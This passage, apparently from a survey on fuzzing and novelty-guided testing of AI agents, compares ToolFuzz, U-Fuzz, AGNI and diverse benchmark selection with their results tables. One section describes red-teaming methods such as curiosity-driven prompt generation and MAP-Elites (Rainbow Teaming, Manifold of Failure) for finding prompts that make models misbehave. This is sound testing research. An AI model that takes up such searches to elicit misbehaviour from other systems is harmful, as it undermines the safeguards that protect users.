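| *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* | About 15,000 |
| *FML-bench*, main experiment | 324 |
| One twelve-hour fuzzing campaign | 1,800 |
| Six methods, five campaigns each | 54,000 |

The last row matches the design Kang and colleagues used for a single task. It would cost about $99,000 at the average price of $1.84, which is expensive but within the range of existing research. The entire main experiment on the agents in *FML-bench* was smaller than the 360 inputs of one campaign, so a fuzzer with that budget would barely get past filling its initial seed pool.

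Stopping runs early could allow more tests within the same budget, as it does in IIFuzzing. *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts an agent's result during the run and stops the run once confidence in the prediction is high enough. This substantially reduced the number of steps while preserving the agents' overall success rates. The tests used fixed benchmarks, but a fuzzer deliberately produces unfamiliar inputs, on which such a predictor may be less reliable.

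Simpler applications allow far more tests. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) ran about 900 tests in each two-hour search and more than a million in total. It compares diversity-guided search with the same search without diversity guidance and with random testing. This design is well suited to isolating the effect of a novelty signal, but a test that takes about eight seconds leaves little time for the long chains of decisions that make agents difficult to test.

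### Red-teaming and tool testing

Researchers brought novelty signals to language models through red-teaming, in which testers look for prompts that make a model misbehave. Around 2024, curiosity-driven methods rewarded a prompt generator for producing prompts unlike its earlier ones. Rainbow Teaming, also from 2024, applied MAP-Elites to the same problem, according to *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026). The purpose was to collect many different prompts instead of minor variations on one.

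*Manifold of Failure* (2026) continues this line of work, comparing MAP-Elites with four other methods at 15,000 queries each. It measures diversity by the number of grid cells in which a method finds a failure. This measure favours MAP-Elites, as it did in the tests of robot and spacecraft policies. This kind of red-teaming also offers little evidence about agents that take dozens of actions, because it tests a model's answers to prompts.

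*ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) tested tool-using agents to find faults in the written documentation that the language model reads to learn how to call the tools. Ordinary fuzzing was no use for this. In several hours of running on a tool, AFL produced no inputs that resembled a realistic request to an agent.

ToolFuzz looks for two kinds of failure. To find requests that crash a tool, it first fuzzes the tool alone and collects arguments that cause errors. A language model then writes a natural request containing such an argument, and ToolFuzz checks whether the agent's tool call fails. In one example, a map tool rejected any query of 100 characters or more, a limit its documentation did not mention.

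Milev and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods, in which a language model read a tool's documentation, with or without its source code, and then wrote test requests. They used 32 publicly available tools and 33 they had written themselves.

| Method | Requests tested | Requests that caused an error | Different errors | Requests per different error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFuzz | 3,297 | 999 | 41 | 80 |
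| Model reads documentation | 28,824 | 11,326 | 38 | 759 |
| Model reads documentation and code | 20,440 | 6,939 | 42 | 487 |

The method with the highest yield, 39%, found the fewest different errors. Most of its failing requests repeated errors it had already found. ToolFuzz found about as many different errors as the other methods but used only a sixth to a ninth as many requests.

To find wrong answers, ToolFuzz writes several versions of a request that mean the same thing. For example, the map tool returned no results for a "grocery store near San Jose" but ten for a "supermarket near San Jose, USA". ToolFuzz reports a failure if the agent's tool calls differ, the tool's results differ, and a language model judges the agent's answer to be implausible. Of the 1,156 requests it reported, 622 were real failures on manual inspection and the other 46% were false alarms. The simpler methods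 found only 11 and 15 real failures, and more than 90% of their reports were false alarms.

The failures ToolFuzz found also helped with repairs. When a language model used them to rewrite a terminal tool's documentation, the agent's success rate on file-management tasks rose from 21.5% to 30.4%. Rewriting the documentation without them raised the rate to 25.4% at most. The repair changed only the documentation, so many of these failures were not the policy's fault in the sense used for driving and walking.

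ToolFuzz does not measure how new a run is, so its experiments do not test whether novelty guidance helps. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) introduces AGNI, a method for changing an agent's environment, and its experiments do not test this either. AGNI starts from tasks that an agent can complete in a command-line terminal. A language model then changes the environment so that an assumption behind the successful run no longer holds, while keeping the task solvable. Performance fell substantially across models and datasets, and agents that did well on the original tasks did not reliably adapt better. The paper uses "novelty" for changes that are new to the agent, and AGNI does not compare runs with earlier ones to decide what to test next.

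### Fuzzing an agent's memory

U-Fuzz does make that comparison. It tests agents with a persistent memory, a store of facts from earlier conversations that the agent searches to answer questions. The stored facts are correct, and the fuzzer looks for cases where the agent uses them wrongly. For example, the memory might contain "Emma lives in Chicago" and a later update, "Emma now lives in Seattle". The agent fails if its search ranks the Chicago entry above the update.

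An input consists of a memory and a question, and U-Fuzz works as follows:

1. Pick a stored input and change either the question or the memory. The fuzzer can rephrase the question, ask about something else, or ask for information that the memory lacks. It can also update or delete a relevant fact, or change an unrelated one.
2. Check that the change is valid, without using the agent's answer.
3. Run the agent on the original and the changed input, using separate copies of the memory, and record the ranked list of facts that it retrieves.
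4. Apply an oracle that suits the change. For example, a rephrased question should get the same answer, and a deleted fact should no longer appear.
5. Keep the changed input if it retrieves a fact that no earlier input in that round had retrieved, or if the ranked list as a whole is new.

Meng and colleagues call the first condition in step 5 "coverage" and the second "novelty". A list that contains a new fact is always a new list, so every input that meets the coverage condition also meets the novelty condition. Coverage can therefore only affect the order in which the fuzzer uses the inputs it has kept. That order also depends on divergence, which measures how much the ranking changes when the fuzzer rephrases a question without changing its meaning.

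This design avoids several of the problems with transcripts. Ranked lists can recur, and they don't depend on the agent's wording. The search also ignores whether a test failed, so it doesn't need a reward that falls gradually. However, the novelty condition may be too easy to satisfy. Ten facts can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, and swapping the last two is enough to make a list new.

Meng and colleagues compared U-Fuzz with four other strategies on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations. They ran 8,000 valid tests per strategy on each of four memory systems and repeated every experiment three times. The table gives the average number of unique failures.

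| Strategy | Mem0 | A-Mem | Graphiti | MemOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mutation | 12.7 | 21.7 | 18.7 | 15.0 |
| Language model chooses mutations | 22.0 | 29.7 | 27.3 | 26.0 |
| Language model predicts failures | 23.3 | 35.7 | 23.3 | 25.3 |
| Coverage only | 27.7 | 31.3 | 30.3 | 30.0 |
| U-Fuzz | 45.3 | 73.3 | 62.0 | 53.7 |

The standard deviation of U-Fuzz's results was at most 3.1, so its lead is unlikely to be due to chance. On a second benchmark, LongMemEval-S, with 4,000 tests, U-Fuzz again found the most failures with every memory system. Failures were rare under every strategy. For Mem0 on LoCoMo, U-Fuzz's yield was 0.57%, compared with 0.16% for random mutation.

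The coverage-only strategy retrieved 47 to 65% of the stored facts at least once in LoCoMo, almost the same as U-Fuzz's 46 to 67%, but U-Fuzz found 1.6 to 2.3 times as many failures. Reaching more of the memory therefore cannot explain the difference, but new rankings of already-retrieved facts could, because they show the agent using the same memory in a different way.

The two strategies may also differ in the order in which they try changes. U-Fuzz keeps a list of every change it could make to its stored inputs and tries each one before making further variations. Meng and colleagues do not say whether the coverage strategy followed the same schedule. The choice of changes matters. With Mem0, U-Fuzz found 33.0 failures when it could change only the questions and 27.0 when it could change only the memory. The memory-only version still used both coverage and novelty to decide which inputs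 to keep. It did better than the coverage strategy with A-Mem and Graphiti, but no better with Mem0.

Meng and colleagues also removed coverage, novelty and divergence one at a time. They conclude that coverage mainly broadens the search, while novelty and divergence help the fuzzer find different behaviour among facts it has already reached. This directly tests the effect of removing a novelty signal on language-model agents, but the paper shows the size of the effects only in a bar chart, so it is hard to tell how many of the extra failures are due to novelty.

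Some commercial systems do not show which facts they retrieve. For these, U-Fuzz turns each answer into an embedding and keeps an input if its answer is unlike all earlier groups of answers. With 2,000 tests for each combination of two memory systems and two language models (GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), this version found more failures than random mutation or mutations chosen by a language model. But it also used U-Fuzz's schedule of changes, and the experiment had no version without the embedding signal, so it is unclear whether the signal helped or the schedule was enough on its own.

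In all these experiments, a test is a question about stored facts. An agent that spends 20 minutes repairing software makes many decisions that depend on earlier ones, and the U-Fuzz results don't show whether novelty would guide a search over such runs.

### Does choosing varied tests help?

A simpler use of diversity is to choose which tasks to run from an existing benchmark. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) let each method run 20% of a benchmark's tasks and counted the failures it found. Several methods ran both with and without diversity, which allows clean comparisons. The table shows the median number of failures found across agents for four of the ten benchmarks: programming tasks (SWE-bench Verified), contest problems (USACO), questions for a general assistant (GAIA) and tasks on websites (Mind2Web).

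| Method | SWE-bench Verified | USACO | GAIA | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.4 | 37.2 | 17.1 | 30.3 |
| Adaptive random | 27.4 | 36.9 | 17.4 | 31.7 |
| Language-model judge | 34.0 | 51.0 | 22.0 | 40.0 |
| Judge with diversity | 46.0 | 52.0 | 23.0 | 41.5 |
| Factor-based judge | 53.0 | 53.0 | 23.0 | 44.0 |
| Factor-based judge with diversity | 51.1 | 53.2 | 22.3 | 41.7 |
| Most failures possible | 100 | 62 | 33 | 48 |

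Adaptive random testing chooses each new test to be unlike the earlier ones. It performed almost the same as plain random selection, and their results differed by at most 1.4 failures on any of the ten benchmarks.

Adding diversity helped the plain language-model judge on SWE-bench Verified, raising the number of failures from 34 to 46. On the other nine benchmarks, the change ranged from one fewer to three more. The factor-based judge was already the better of the two on SWE-bench Verified. Adding diversity to it lowered the count on six benchmarks and raised it on three, always by small amounts. Diversity probably helped the plain judge because that judge kept choosing similar tasks. A judge that better predicts which tasks are hard would have less to gain.

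Asking a language model for varied tests probably doesn't replace measuring their variety. *Evaluating LLMs on Sequential API Call Through Automated Test Generation* (2025) compared ways of generating programs that call a series of software functions. It measured variety by counting the different pairs of consecutive calls in the programs. A language model working alone covered significantly fewer pairs than a random generator.

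Both experiments measure how much the test inputs differ from each other, while MDPFuzz and CureFuzz look for new behaviour during a run. Two very different tasks can lead an agent through much the same steps. The weak results for adaptive random testing therefore suggest that varying the inputs alone may not help much, but they don't show whether a measure based on the agent's actions would do better.
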